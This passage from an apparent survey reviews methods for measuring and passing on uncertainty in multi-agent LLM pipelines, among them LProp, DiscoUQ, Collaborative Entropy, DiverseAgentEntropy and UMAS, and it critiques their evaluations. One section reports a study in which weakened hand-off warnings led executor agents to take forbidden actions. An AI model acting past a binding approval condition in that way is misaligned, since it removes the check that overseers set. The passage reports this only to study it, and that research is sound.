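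The writer's score does not reflect the 0.55. A researcher that was 99% sure of the eight-hour reading could have sent the same sentence, and the writer's score would still be 0.03, even though the recommendation would then be right 96% of the time.

Other single-model scores also miss this uncertainty. P(True) and stated confidence assess the recommendation against a plan that already assumes eight hours, and resampling the writer's text starts from the same plan. Even rerunning the whole team may not help, because every run ends in discharge if the researcher always passes on the likelier time.

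The doubtful finding also changes form as agents pass it on, from a time of onset to a plan and then to a paragraph of advice. Singh and Pawar, in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted false facts at the first stage of such pipelines and describe a similar sequence, in which a false number becomes part of a calculation, then of a narrative, and finally a conclusion that an editing agent has approved. They model these forms as the states of a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and estimate escape probabilities of 24.6% at the first boundary and 48.3% at the second. Detection becomes harder with each change of form, so checking the researcher's sentence should catch more errors than checking the writer's paragraph.

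### Measuring both ends of a hand-off

*Lost in Communication* studies a single hand-off, in which a subagent answers a question and an orchestrator relays the answer. It computes four standard uncertainty scores for both agents, using three open-weight models and tasks that involve stored knowledge, estimates of magnitude, and tool use. The orchestrator's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the subagent's, even when the relayed content was fixed. The paper calls this loss "vanishing uncertainty".

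Relaying a false sentence is as easy as relaying a true one, which may explain much of the result. The weak correlation means the orchestrator's score is a poor substitute for the subagent's. It doesn't show how much useful information was lost, because that depends on how well the subagent's score separated right replies from wrong ones.

### Confidence laundering: the argument and the measurements

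Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that the format of a hand-off causes the loss. Before an agent commits to a message, it has a distribution $\pi$ over the messages it might send. The interface $\Phi$ turns this distribution into one message, and two different distributions can produce the same one:

$$\pi_1\neq\pi_2,\qquad \Phi(\pi_1)=\Phi(\pi_2)=y^*$$

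In their example, an agent chooses among three search queries. It may strongly favour the first, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, or barely prefer it, with 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The entropies are 0.23 and 1.10, the second being close to the maximum for three options. The search tool receives the same query in both cases, so any score $g(y^*)$ computed from the query alone is also the same.

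Shi and colleagues distinguish propagation, in which the message carries some record of the doubt, from re-estimation, in which the next agent judges the message from scratch. Re-estimation can detect a weak message but can't recover how close the original decision was. The researchers expect the next agent to trust a doubtful decision too much when it arrives as a valid query, a complete data field or a fluent answer, and they call this "confidence laundering".

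The first part of this argument is simple mathematics and holds for any component that receives only the message. Many agents, however, also receive the original question or some of the evidence. An agent that had everything the researcher read could work out the uncertainty again, but it would have to repeat the researcher's work. The loss is most serious when the earlier agent saw something that later agents can't.

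The second part, that later agents trust such messages too much, is a claim about behaviour, so it needs experimental evidence. Shi and colleagues report that passing on an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every model they evaluated. Their more detailed experiment instead tests how well one can recover the first agent's uncertainty from what it hands over.

For that experiment, the small model Qwen-1.5B answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires facts from several documents. It wrote a search query, read the web results and gave an answer. The researchers sampled 20 answers per question and labelled the question "uncertain" if the answers had high semantic entropy. They then tested how well a predictor could recover this label from different kinds of hand-off.

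| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and a signal from the model's hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Hidden states are the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They carried the most information about the label, but the label measures consistency rather than correctness.

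The low result for numerical scores also applies only to the number that the agent passed on. Semantic entropy is a single number too, and passing it on would give an AUROC of 1 because it defines the label. The accuracy achieved with the written description should also be compared with a baseline. In a breakdown of 600 questions, 79% had high uncertainty under a strict threshold. If the predictor's labels had a similar balance, always predicting "uncertain" would have been about as accurate as using the written description.

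In the same breakdown, the proportion of high-uncertainty questions was 78% for those that HotpotQA labels easy, 82% for medium and 77% for hard. A later agent therefore couldn't have inferred the first agent's uncertainty from HotpotQA's difficulty label.

### Debate between agents with different roles

Debate gives agents a chance to challenge a doubtful finding before it becomes a premise. In some of the debates in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, agents had roles such as evidence reader, skeptic, verifier and synthesizer. Every agent first answered independently and stated its confidence. In later rounds, each read the others' previous answers, confidences and explanations before revising its own. Evidence that only one agent holds therefore reaches the others only if that agent includes it in its explanation.

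A debate ended when the agents agreed or after five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator decided using their final answers and explanations but not their stated confidences. In hierarchical versions, a supervisor could instead ask questions and guide the discussion before deciding.

Roles alone seem to have made little difference. On HotpotQA, teams that saw only the question answered 32% to 39% of questions correctly, compared with 67% to 76% for teams with roles and 74% to 78% for teams with tools. Access to evidence is therefore a more likely reason for the improvement than roles. In matched comparisons, explicit roles had no detectable effect on the failure rate. Access to retrieval lowered that rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another benchmark of multi-step questions.

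The study classified the failures in 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer, across all the designs it tested. One debate could have several failures. In 62.1% of these debates, agents kept a wrong framing after a correction or a competing framing had appeared, and in 59.6% they agreed too early. A moderator or hierarchy contributed to the failure in 42.9%, and the division of roles or access to information contributed in 12.2%.

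Successful debates contain many of the same mistakes as failed ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both on the six benchmarks that did not involve code. A wrong framing persisted in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones, which suggests that failure depends more on whether agents correct a mistake than on whether they make one. The size of this gap is less certain because a language model labelled the debates, and its prompt presupposed failure for the failed ones but hid the outcome of the successful ones.

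The agents' stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was probably more informative in the first round than at the end of the debate. It rose by an average of 5.5 points in debates that ended with a correct answer and 10.5 points in those that ended with a wrong one, reaching 93.1 and 89.3. These averages imply first-round values of about 87.6 and 78.9, so the gap between correct and wrong debates shrank from 8.7 points to 3.8. The averages cover all designs and do not separate the roles.

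### Why a critic's confidence means something different

In those debates, even a skeptic gives its own answer, so its confidence means the same thing as any other agent's. Critics in many pipelines only comment on another agent's answer, so a critic's confidence of 0.9 may mean either that it has found no mistake or that it is almost sure there is one. Suppose the planner is 0.9 confident in discharge and the critic is 0.9 confident that discharge is unsafe. Averaging the two gives 0.9, even though the agents disagree.

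The value of a critic's verdict depends on how often the critic accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, so reversing the sign for objections is not enough. The table shows the results of Bayes' rule for three invented critics, given a proposer that is right 70% of the time.

| Critic | Objects to wrong answers | Objects to right answers | Answer is right after approval | Answer is right after an objection |
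|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks independently | 80% | 10% | 91% | 23% |
| Shares the proposer's blind spots | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |
| Has instructions to find fault | 80% | 60% | 82% | 64% |

All three critics could state a confidence of 0.95 every time, even though approval from the second adds little to the proposer's original 70% and an objection from the third still leaves the answer more likely right than wrong. Token probabilities don't solve the problem, since "no problems found" can be a highly predictable reply whether or not the critic has checked anything. The rates in the table can be estimated from answers marked right or wrong, but each role and prompt needs its own estimates. The rates may also change if the proposer and critic start using the same model.

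### Sending the doubt in words or numbers

The simplest remedy is to state the uncertainty in the message. In the triage example, the researcher could write, "The records conflict: eight hours (0.55) or two hours (0.45)." This adds a few tokens and gives the planner a reason to order a second test. How much it helps depends on whether the planner acts on the uncertainty and repeats it in the next message.

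Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied how written warnings change when agents hand work on, although these warnings concerned missing approvals rather than uncertain facts. In each of 1,296 cases, a reviewing agent correctly identified a condition that had to be met before an action could go ahead. Another agent then wrote the hand-off, and an executor chose an action without seeing the original policy. When the hand-off left responsibility for the condition to someone else, the condition was no longer presented as binding in 76.7% of cases, and the executor took a forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated compression weakened the warning in 97.2% of cases but led to a forbidden action in only 31.9%. An acceptable final action is therefore poor evidence that the warning was passed on intact.

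The full warning stated that work must stop, what was missing, who could resolve it and what to do meanwhile. Across 128 runs with the same damaged hand-offs, restoring it raised the executor's recognition of the condition from 6.2% to 99.2% and cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, adding only the instruction to stop also cut forbidden actions to zero, while naming only the missing condition left them at 73.4%.

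These results are partly due to the executor's instructions, which were to treat explicit blockers as binding and caveats as non-binding. The closest lesson for uncertain findings is that a message should include the practical consequence of the doubt. "Do not discharge until someone confirms the time of onset" is more likely to affect the plan than "onset time somewhat uncertain".

The evidence behind a report may matter more than the warning. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a subagent sends its orchestrator a summary of its progress and uncertainty, a request for a change, and the supporting observations from its tools. Removing any of these lowered success on the agent benchmark GAIA2, and removing the observations lowered it most. The comparison averaged only two runs per version, so small differences would mean little.

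A monitoring program can also track uncertainty from one agent to the next without changing the messages. Liu and colleagues, for example, combine the risk each output inherits with the risk it adds. This can improve the score for the final answer, but the planner's messages still contain nothing to prompt it to ask about the time of onset.

### Passing on internal states: LProp

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, pass on several possible answers together with information from the model's hidden states. For each candidate answer $a_i$, the first agent sends a weight $w_i$, which is its current probability, and a vector $h_i$ that summarises the hidden state associated with that answer. In most tasks the vector has 64 numbers. The receiving agent doesn't see the first agent's private evidence, but it gets new public evidence and updates the weights:

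$$w_i^{\text{new}}\propto\bigl[(1-\alpha)\,w_i+\alpha\,p_i\bigr]\,e^{\rho_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ given the public evidence, and $\alpha$ is the weight on that evidence. The correction $\rho_i$ depends on the vector and the new evidence. Small trained networks supply these adjustments, and the language model stays unchanged. In some tasks, $\alpha$ is zero, which leaves only the correction.

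In the triage example, the weights start at 0.55 for eight hours and 0.45 for two. Suppose a later report assigns 0.3 to eight hours and 0.7 to two. With $\alpha=0.5$ and no further correction, the weights become 0.425 and 0.575. Corrections of −0.5 for eight hours and +0.5 for two would move them to 0.21 and 0.79. The planner can switch to two hours because the message still included the less likely time.

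In one recorded case that works the same way, the first agent to answer a multiple-choice statistics question gave the wrong answer D a probability of 0.92 and the right answer B only 0.05. A public derivation raised B to 0.77, and a check of that derivation raised it to 0.87. The uncertainty of the leading answer, measured as one minus its probability, went from 0.08 for D to 0.23 for B, then fell to 0.13. Shi and colleagues chose this case after seeing the results, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

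LProp detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.85 in tests with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on yes/no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA), mathematics questions from MMLU, and HotpotQA. In each of the eight model-dataset combinations, its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.28 higher than that of the best of four other methods. It also used the fewest tokens. On BoolQ with Qwen, it used 578 tokens per question, compared with 4,733 for AUQ, which stores confidence and explanations as text and prompts the agent to reconsider.

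The AUROC comparison has two weaknesses. Each method produced its own final answers, so AUROC was not measured on the same set of right and wrong answers. LProp was also trained on between 512 and 4,096 marked questions in each setting, while the other methods were trained only if their designs required it.

A second experiment compares the options for what to send more fairly. It used Qwen3-8B with the same questions and evidence throughout and varied the hand-off. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

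| Benchmark | First agent's answer | Probabilities only | Written summary of up to 128 tokens | Full LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 70.9% | 78.1% | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| StrategyQA | 65.2% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 75.2% |
| MMLU mathematics | 89.5% | 89.8% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| HotpotQA | 47.9% | 47.3% | 49.6% | 51.4% |

The hidden-state signal scored highest on every benchmark, but it beat the written summary by less than two points. Over all 2,306 questions, the summary achieved 83% of LProp's net gain in right answers. The summary covered the first agent's private evidence, which fits the finding that an orchestrator needs the observations behind a report. Passing only probabilities clearly helped on BoolQ but helped very little elsewhere. These figures measure whether the team corrected its answers, so they don't establish which hand-off produces the best uncertainty score.

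LProp also can't recover an answer the first agent didn't sample. On HotpotQA, the first agent samples four answers, and all other answers go into a category called "other", which the receiver can't select. The first agent was wrong on 267 of the 512 questions, and LProp corrected only 21 of those errors.

The method needs access to hidden states, which most commercial models don't provide, and its trained parts work only with the model they were fitted to. The token counts leave out training and don't translate directly into running time. A team that combines models from different vendors would have to rely on text, such as candidate answers with their probabilities and a short summary of the evidence for each.

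## Scores computed from the agents' final answers

The simplest score counts how many agents gave each answer, which requires no token probabilities or further model calls. More elaborate scores also use repeated samples from each model, the agents' written reasoning, or a short exchange between agents before the count.

### Three ways to count votes

Suppose $N$ agents answer a question and $n_1\ge n_2\ge\dots$ are the votes for each answer, starting with the most common. (Free-text answers need grouping by meaning first, as in semantic entropy.) The vote share $v$, the margin over the runner-up $m$, and the answer entropy $H$ are

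$$v=\frac{n_1}{N},\qquad m=\frac{n_1-n_2}{N},\qquad H=-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\log\frac{n_k}{N}$$

If only two answers are possible, all three scores rank questions in the same order, but with more possible answers their rankings can conflict. The table compares ten agents that split 6–1–1–1–1 with ten that split 6–4. Its last two rows show how often the winning answer is right under two hypothetical models of how agents make mistakes.

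| | 6–1–1–1–1 | 6–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Margin | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| Winner is right if wrong answers scatter evenly | 99.6% | 94.1% |
| Winner is right if scatter signals a misconception | Under 0.1% | 68% |

In the first model, a question has five options. Each agent independently gives the right one with probability 0.5 and each wrong one with probability 0.125. If every option is equally likely to be right beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

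$$\Pr(\text{winner is right})=\frac{r^{\,n_1}}{\sum_k r^{\,n_k}},\qquad r=\frac{0.5}{0.125}=4$$

where the sum includes options with no votes. Each extra vote multiplies an answer's odds by 4, so the comparison between two answers depends only on the difference in their votes. One rival with four votes is a greater threat than four rivals with one vote each, and the margin ranks the two splits correctly.

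The second model has two equally common kinds of question. On the first kind, each agent gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and one particular wrong answer otherwise. On the second kind, each agent gives the same wrong answer, a shared misconception, with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks evenly among four other answers, one of which is right. A 6–1–1–1–1 split can come only from the second kind, where the most common answer is almost always the misconception. Entropy therefore ranks the splits correctly, unlike the margin.

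Vote share ignores how the dissenting agents split among the other answers, which is harmless only if that split carries no information. Huang and colleagues found that vote share can also be well above or well below the panel's accuracy, depending on the task and topology.

The choice between vote share and entropy matters less for ranking in small teams. *DiscoUQ* (Jiang, 2026) ran five independent agents on four benchmarks and found a mean AUROC of 0.770 for vote share and 0.769 for entropy. Five votes can split in only a few ways, so entropy adds little beyond distinguishing a 3–2 split from a 3–1–1 split.

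Calibration differed much more, with a mean ECE of 0.084 for vote share and 0.206 for entropy. Jiang turned entropy into a confidence score by dividing it by its maximum for the number of possible answers and subtracting the result from 1. On a yes/no question, this gives a 3–2 majority a confidence of only 0.03. The choice of divisor can also change how splits rank. With five possible answers, the 6–1–1–1–1 split gets 0.24 and the 6–4 split gets 0.58. Dividing instead by the maximum for the number of different answers the agents gave leaves the first at 0.24 but lowers the second to 0.03.

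### Uncertainty within models and between them

A single vote doesn't show how close an agent came to answering differently. Sampling each model several times gives a distribution over answers for each one. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, combine these distributions into a score called Collaborative Entropy. For $K$ models with answer distributions $p_i$, semantic entropies $\mathrm{SE}_i$, and weights $w_i$ that add up to 1,

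$$U_{\mathrm{CoE}}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathrm{SE}_i+\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p),\qquad \bar p=\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,p_i$$

The first term is the average uncertainty within the models. The second measures how far each model's distribution is from the weighted average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$. Sun and colleagues caution that the second term may also reflect differences in style.

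The weights affect the second term but not the first. Since the entropy of the average distribution is $H(\bar p)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{SE}_i+\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)$, the score can also be written as

$$U_{\mathrm{CoE}}=H(\bar p)+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Bigl(\frac1K-w_i\Bigr)\mathrm{SE}_i$$

With equal weights, the last sum is zero, so Collaborative Entropy is the entropy of the pooled answers. Its split into two terms is then the one that Qiao and colleagues applied to debates. The sum is also zero if every model has the same entropy.

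With unequal weights, the score can include uncertainty that hardly affects the pooled answer. Suppose model A always answers "stay", while model B is evenly divided between "stay" and "go home". With equal weights, the pooled entropy and the score are both 0.56. If A gets a weight of 0.9, the pooled entropy drops to 0.20, but the score drops only to 0.48 because it still includes half of B's entropy.

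Sun and colleagues tested the score with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They report using 200 questions from each of two benchmarks, TriviaQA and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages). The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA.

| Score | Llama and Qwen | All three models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean semantic entropy (baseline) | 0.670 | 0.687 |
| First term alone | 0.666 | 0.673 |
| Second term alone | 0.661 | 0.716 |
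| Collaborative Entropy | 0.683 | 0.772 |

The first two rows should be identical, since both are the mean semantic entropy of the models, but they differ by up to 0.014. That difference is as large as Collaborative Entropy's lead over the baseline with two models. The lead with three models is larger, but it may be based on very few questions. All twelve single-model accuracies that Sun and colleagues report are multiples of 2.5%, which would be very unlikely with 200 questions but would always happen with 40. With 40 questions, an AUROC of 0.772 would have a standard error of about 0.08.

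Collaborative Entropy also gave no advantage over its first term alone in deciding which answers to reject, since both produced the same accuracy at every rejection level. On SQuAD its AUROC reached 0.878 with three models, but the individual models answered only 7.5% to 15% of the validation questions correctly, so there were few right answers to rank. The baselines don't include the entropy of the pooled answers, which would have matched Collaborative Entropy exactly if the models were weighted equally.

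Sun and colleagues also use the score to guide how the models combine their answers. They report a 39-point accuracy gain with Kullback–Leibler divergence, compared with 20.5 to 27.5 points with three other divergences. The published procedure doesn't explain these differences, because it replaces each model's distribution with its most common answer, which makes every entropy zero. It then updates the weights using only those entropies, so equal weights stay equal whichever divergence is used.

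### What the agents disagree about

Answers with the same vote share can warrant different levels of confidence. Suppose three triage agents answer "stay" and two answer "catheter laboratory". The vote share for "stay" is 0.6 whether the two dissenters noticed a change in the heart tracing that the others missed or read the same evidence and made a weaker argument.

Jiang's method, DiscoUQ, scores such differences. Its five agents run the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, with prompts for different styles of reasoning, one of them a devil's advocate. If the vote isn't unanimous, a further call to the model reads all five explanations and rates

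- how much evidence the majority and minority share
- how much new information the minority brings
- how strong the minority's argument is
- how certain the majority's language sounds
- how complex the reasoning is
- whether the two sides diverge early, midway or only at the conclusion.

A second set of features is computed from embeddings of the explanations, without such a call. A separate encoder turns each explanation into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Seven features describe the geometry of the five embeddings, such as their overall spread and the distance between the centres of the majority and minority groups.

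The main version, DiscoUQ-LLM, combines the ratings $f_k$ and the vote share using logistic regression:

$$\Pr(\text{majority is right})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-b-\sum_k\beta_k f_k\right)}$$

Fitting $b$ and the coefficients $\beta_k$ requires answers marked right or wrong. Jiang had 500 to 817 marked questions from each of four benchmarks: StrategyQA, MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge (school science). In each test, Jiang fitted the classifier on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and scored the remaining fifth. DiscoUQ-Embed does the same with the embedding features, and DiscoUQ-Learn feeds both sets of features and the agents' stated confidence into a small neural network. The figures below are means over the four benchmarks, except the counts of extra calls, which are totals for all 2,750 questions.

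| Score | AUROC | ECE | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.770 | 0.084 | 0 |
| Mean stated confidence of the majority | 0.724 | 0.128 | 13,750 |
| One model reads all five answers | 0.791 | 0.098 | 2,750 |
| DiscoUQ-Embed | 0.773 | 0.040 | 0 |
| DiscoUQ-LLM | 0.802 | 0.036 | 1,624 |
| DiscoUQ-Learn | 0.790 | 0.042 | 15,374 |

Ranking improves modestly, and adding embeddings to vote share barely helps. ECE improves more, but the comparison is unfair because Jiang fitted the DiscoUQ scores to marked answers and left the other scores unfitted. Fitting vote share to the same answers would probably have removed much of its calibration error.

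The AUROC in the third row of the table is also not directly comparable, because that model gives its own answer and confidence after reading the five agents' responses, so the set of right and wrong answers is different. The model can be the better choice even with a lower AUROC. On MMLU, its AUROC was 0.822 and DiscoUQ-LLM's was 0.870, but a system could accept 91% of the model's answers at 95% accuracy, compared with 66% of the majority answers ranked by DiscoUQ-LLM. On TruthfulQA, it could accept 71% of the model's answers and 78% of the majority answers.

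The most useful rating on StrategyQA was how certain the majority sounded. Removing it lowered AUROC from 0.706 to 0.683, while vote share alone gave 0.637. Evidence for the more intuitive patterns is thin. For example, Jiang reports that majorities are more reliable when the two sides share evidence and disagree only about the conclusion. Among closely divided StrategyQA votes, such majorities were right on 60% of 116 questions, compared with 25% of only eight questions where the sides shared little evidence.

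The coefficients transferred well between subjects. When Jiang fitted DiscoUQ-LLM on three benchmarks and tested it on the fourth, its mean AUROC was still 0.802. A new task may not need its own marked answers, although all the tests used the same agents. Huang and colleagues later used DiscoUQ as a baseline for teams of agents that communicate.

Mixing models made vote share more informative. When two of the five agents ran Llama-3.1-8B instead of Qwen, vote share's AUROC rose from 0.798 to 0.881 on TruthfulQA and from 0.647 to 0.675 on StrategyQA. DiscoUQ-LLM's lead over vote share shrank from about 0.07 to 0.02 on TruthfulQA and from about 0.06 to 0.01 on StrategyQA.

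### Asking for the same fact in different ways

A model may give the same wrong answer repeatedly only because of how the question is worded. Feng, Htut and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* that a model can answer a question confidently but wrongly, then give the correct answer to a differently worded question that requires the same fact. Their method, DiverseAgentEntropy, uses this inconsistency to estimate what the model knows.

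The method starts by generating several questions that all require the same fact. If the original is "What is the capital of Australia?", the others might include a paraphrase and "How far is Sydney from Australia's capital?" A different agent answers each question, and all agents run the same model. The agents then talk in pairs. In each round, an agent reads the question and latest answer of a peer that disagrees with it about the original question, then keeps or revises its own answer. The exchange ends when all agents agree, every agent has kept its answer for two rounds, or the exchange reaches a fixed limit.

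If the exchange lasted $R$ rounds and agent $j$ changed its answer in $r_j$ of them, its weight is

$$w_j=\frac{R-r_j+1}{\sum_i (R-r_i+1)}$$

The score is the entropy of the weighted votes. Suppose that after a four-round exchange, three agents answer "Canberra" and two answer "Sydney". The first three changed their answers 0, 0 and 1 times, and the other two changed theirs 3 and 2 times. The weights are 5, 5, 4, 2 and 3 before they are divided by their sum. "Canberra" gets 14/19 of the weight, or 0.74, and the entropy is 0.58, compared with 0.67 under equal weights.

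The weighting gives less weight to agents that change their answers. This makes sense if they change them because they are guessing, but it also penalises an agent that corrects a mistake, while an agent that keeps the same wrong answer throughout retains full weight. If all agents give the same final answer, the entropy is zero whatever the weights.

Feng and colleagues prove that the weighted distribution converges to the model's true belief as the numbers of questions and rounds grow, if the model knows the answer. The proof assumes that all but a limited number of rounds bring agents closer to that belief on average. The agents in Choi and colleagues' counting model don't meet this condition, because reading peers' answers doesn't move them towards the truth on average. The theorem therefore applies only if real exchanges favour correct answers, and Feng and colleagues tested this separately.

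Compared with scores based on repeated answers to one question, the method improved AUROC by 3.8% on PopQA (facts about little-known subjects), 7.5% on FreshQA (which includes recent events) and 5.2% on TruthfulQA. The number of model calls grows with both the number of agents and the number of rounds. Five agents and four rounds take up to 25 calls, plus those needed to write the questions.

### Several agents compared with one model

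Whether such interaction is worthwhile depends on what one model can do with a better prompt. Wang and Zhang tested 24 black-box methods with four models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini), using 500 questions from each of four datasets. Only two of the methods use multiple agents. Wang and Zhang describe DiverseAgentEntropy but did not test it.

In the first, Collab, five agents with assigned skills propose answers and confidences. Five general agents then deliberate over the proposals. The most common answer among the general agents becomes the final answer, and its mean confidence is the score.

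The second, ArgLLMs, builds a tree of arguments for and against one answer. The model gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1. If the supporting arguments have strengths $s_i$ and the attacking ones $a_j$, an answer with initial confidence $c$ ends with

$$c'=\begin{cases}c+\delta(1-c)&\text{if }\delta>0\\ c+\delta c&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \delta=\prod_j(1-a_j)-\prod_i(1-s_i)$$

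The same rule applies to arguments about other arguments, starting at the bottom of the tree and moving up. With $c=0.6$, one supporting argument at 0.8 and one attacking argument at 0.5, confidence rises to 0.72. A second supporting argument at 0.8 raises confidence to 0.78, even if that argument only restates the first.

The table compares the two with single-model methods. "Open" is the average over three datasets with free-text answers, and "choice" is TruthfulQA with fixed options. Verbalized probability distribution (VPD) asks the model to list candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1. SteerConf repeats the question with prompts that encourage more or less caution. It then combines the stated confidences with a measure of how stable the confidences and answers are across those prompts.

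| Method | AUROC, open | ECE, open | AUROC, choice | ECE, choice | Cost label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after reasoning, one pass | 0.722 | 0.235 | 0.758 | 0.173 | Low/medium |
| VPD, one pass | 0.771 | 0.141 | 0.795 | 0.089 | Low/medium |
| VPD, five samples | 0.825 | 0.086 | 0.844 | 0.060 | Low/medium |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.761 | 0.156 | 0.692 | 0.166 | Medium |
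| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 | 0.765 | 0.099 | Medium |
| Collab | 0.787 | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.096 | High |
| ArgLLMs | 0.721 | 0.198 | 0.772 | 0.139 | Medium |

Collab ranked answers better than semantic entropy did, but VPD with five samples beat both multi-agent methods on every measure in the table. One pass of VPD came within two points of Collab's AUROC on open questions and exceeded it on multiple choice. Collab uses ten agents, so it needs at least ten calls, while one pass of VPD needs one. Wang and Zhang rate compute only as low, medium or high, so we can't compare accuracy per call more exactly.

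The extra agents didn't improve accuracy much either. Collab answered 68.7% of open questions correctly, compared with 69.6% for a single low-temperature answer. On multiple-choice questions, Collab got 77.4% right, compared with 75.7% for the single answer.

Wang and Zhang suggest that Collab's deliberation lets the majority sway agents with minority answers, which can reinforce a wrong consensus. For ArgLLMs, they suggest that arguments sometimes concern side issues and that overconfidence in individual arguments carries up the tree. Both explanations are plausible, but the benchmark didn't test them. These two methods also can't represent all multi-agent scoring. Neither uses several different models, the setting in which Jiang found the vote itself more informative.

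### When every agent gives the same wrong answer

If all the agents give the same answer, the vote share and margin are 1 and the entropy is 0, even if the answer is wrong. Sun and colleagues prove that Collaborative Entropy is zero exactly when every model puts all its probability on one meaning. They label this state "We are very sure", but the proof doesn't depend on whether the meaning is correct.

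Such cases are common on some tasks. Jiang's agents were unanimous on 47% of the StrategyQA questions. Yet ranking answers by vote share let the system accept answers to only 1.6% of all questions while keeping 90% accuracy. This implies that more than a tenth of the unanimous answers were wrong. No vote-share threshold can reject those errors without also rejecting the correct unanimous answers.

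DiverseAgentEntropy can help before the agents agree, because a different question may produce a different answer. Feng and colleagues examined 50 questions whose answers the model definitely did not know. The agents settled on "I don't know" in 54% of cases and failed to converge in 36%, but in the other 10% (five questions) they converged on a wrong answer. With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

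Jiang reports that DiscoUQ-LLM separated right from wrong unanimous answers on StrategyQA with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance, and credits stated confidence and an earlier analysis of the explanations. But DiscoUQ-LLM doesn't use stated confidence, and according to Jiang's description, it skips the analysis and fills in default values when the vote is unanimous, so it's unclear why it did better than chance. Telling a sound consensus from a shared mistake more reliably would require information that the final answers don't contain, such as token probabilities or the messages that led to those answers.

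## Scores computed from the record of a single run

The software can record every message in a team's run, the probability of every token and which agent read what. Two methods from 2026 compute an uncertainty score from that record, so the team doesn't have to run again. UMAS (Li and colleagues, October) averages confidence over all the messages. PropUQ-MAS (Liu and colleagues, August) traces the risk of error from each message to the ones that used it.

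Earlier methods similarly estimated uncertainty for a single agent working in several steps. SAUP, from Qiwei Zhao and colleagues' *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent* (2025), weights the uncertainty of each step by the agent's situation. Li and colleagues note that SAUP requires training a hidden Markov model (which describes a process moving between unobserved states) on marked answers from the domain it will score. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues' *UProp* (2025) samples several versions of one agent's chain of decisions. Both methods treat the record as a single sequence of steps, which doesn't fit a debate or a hub, where one agent reads the output of several others.

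### How UMAS updates an agent's confidence

UMAS starts from the sequence log-probability of each message. Let $c_i^{(t)}$ be that number for agent $i$ in round $t$. Each agent also has an updated confidence $\tilde c_i^{(t)}$, which in the first round is simply $c_i^{(1)}$. In every later round, UMAS compares the agent's previous updated confidence with those of the $n$ peers whose messages it has just read. Rearranged into one line, the trust weight is

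$$w_i^{(t)}=\frac1n\sum_{j}\sigma\!\left(1-\frac{\tilde c_j^{(t-1)}}{\tilde c_i^{(t-1)}}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Log-probabilities are negative, so the ratio is above 1 for a peer that is less confident than the agent, and such a peer lowers the trust weight. The weight then decides how far the agent's confidence moves from its old value towards the log-probability of its new message:

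$$\tilde c_i^{(t)}=\bigl(1-w_i^{(t)}\bigr)\,\tilde c_i^{(t-1)}+w_i^{(t)}\,c_i^{(t)}$$

The team's uncertainty is the mean of the updated confidences over all nodes $V$ of the execution graph, with the sign reversed:

$$U=-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i,t}\tilde c_i^{(t)}$$

Suppose an agent's confidence was −40, it has read one peer, and its new answer has a log-probability of −15.

| Peer's confidence | Trust weight | Updated confidence |
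|---|---|---|
| −20 (more confident than the agent) | 0.62 | −24.4 |
| −40 (equally confident) | 0.50 | −27.5 |
| −80 (less confident) | 0.27 | −33.3 |

Under the formula, the trust weight can't exceed $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73, which it reaches when a peer's log-probability is zero. At least about 27% of the old value therefore remains, so the weight can't approach 1 and let the agent's confidence follow its new answer, as Li and colleagues describe.

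A less credible peer also doesn't always make the team look less certain, because it only keeps the agent's confidence closer to its old value. If an agent's old confidence is −15 and its new answer has a confidence of −40, reading a peer at −7.5 updates the agent's confidence to −30.6. Reading a less credible peer, at −30, updates it to −21.7, so the agent looks more confident.

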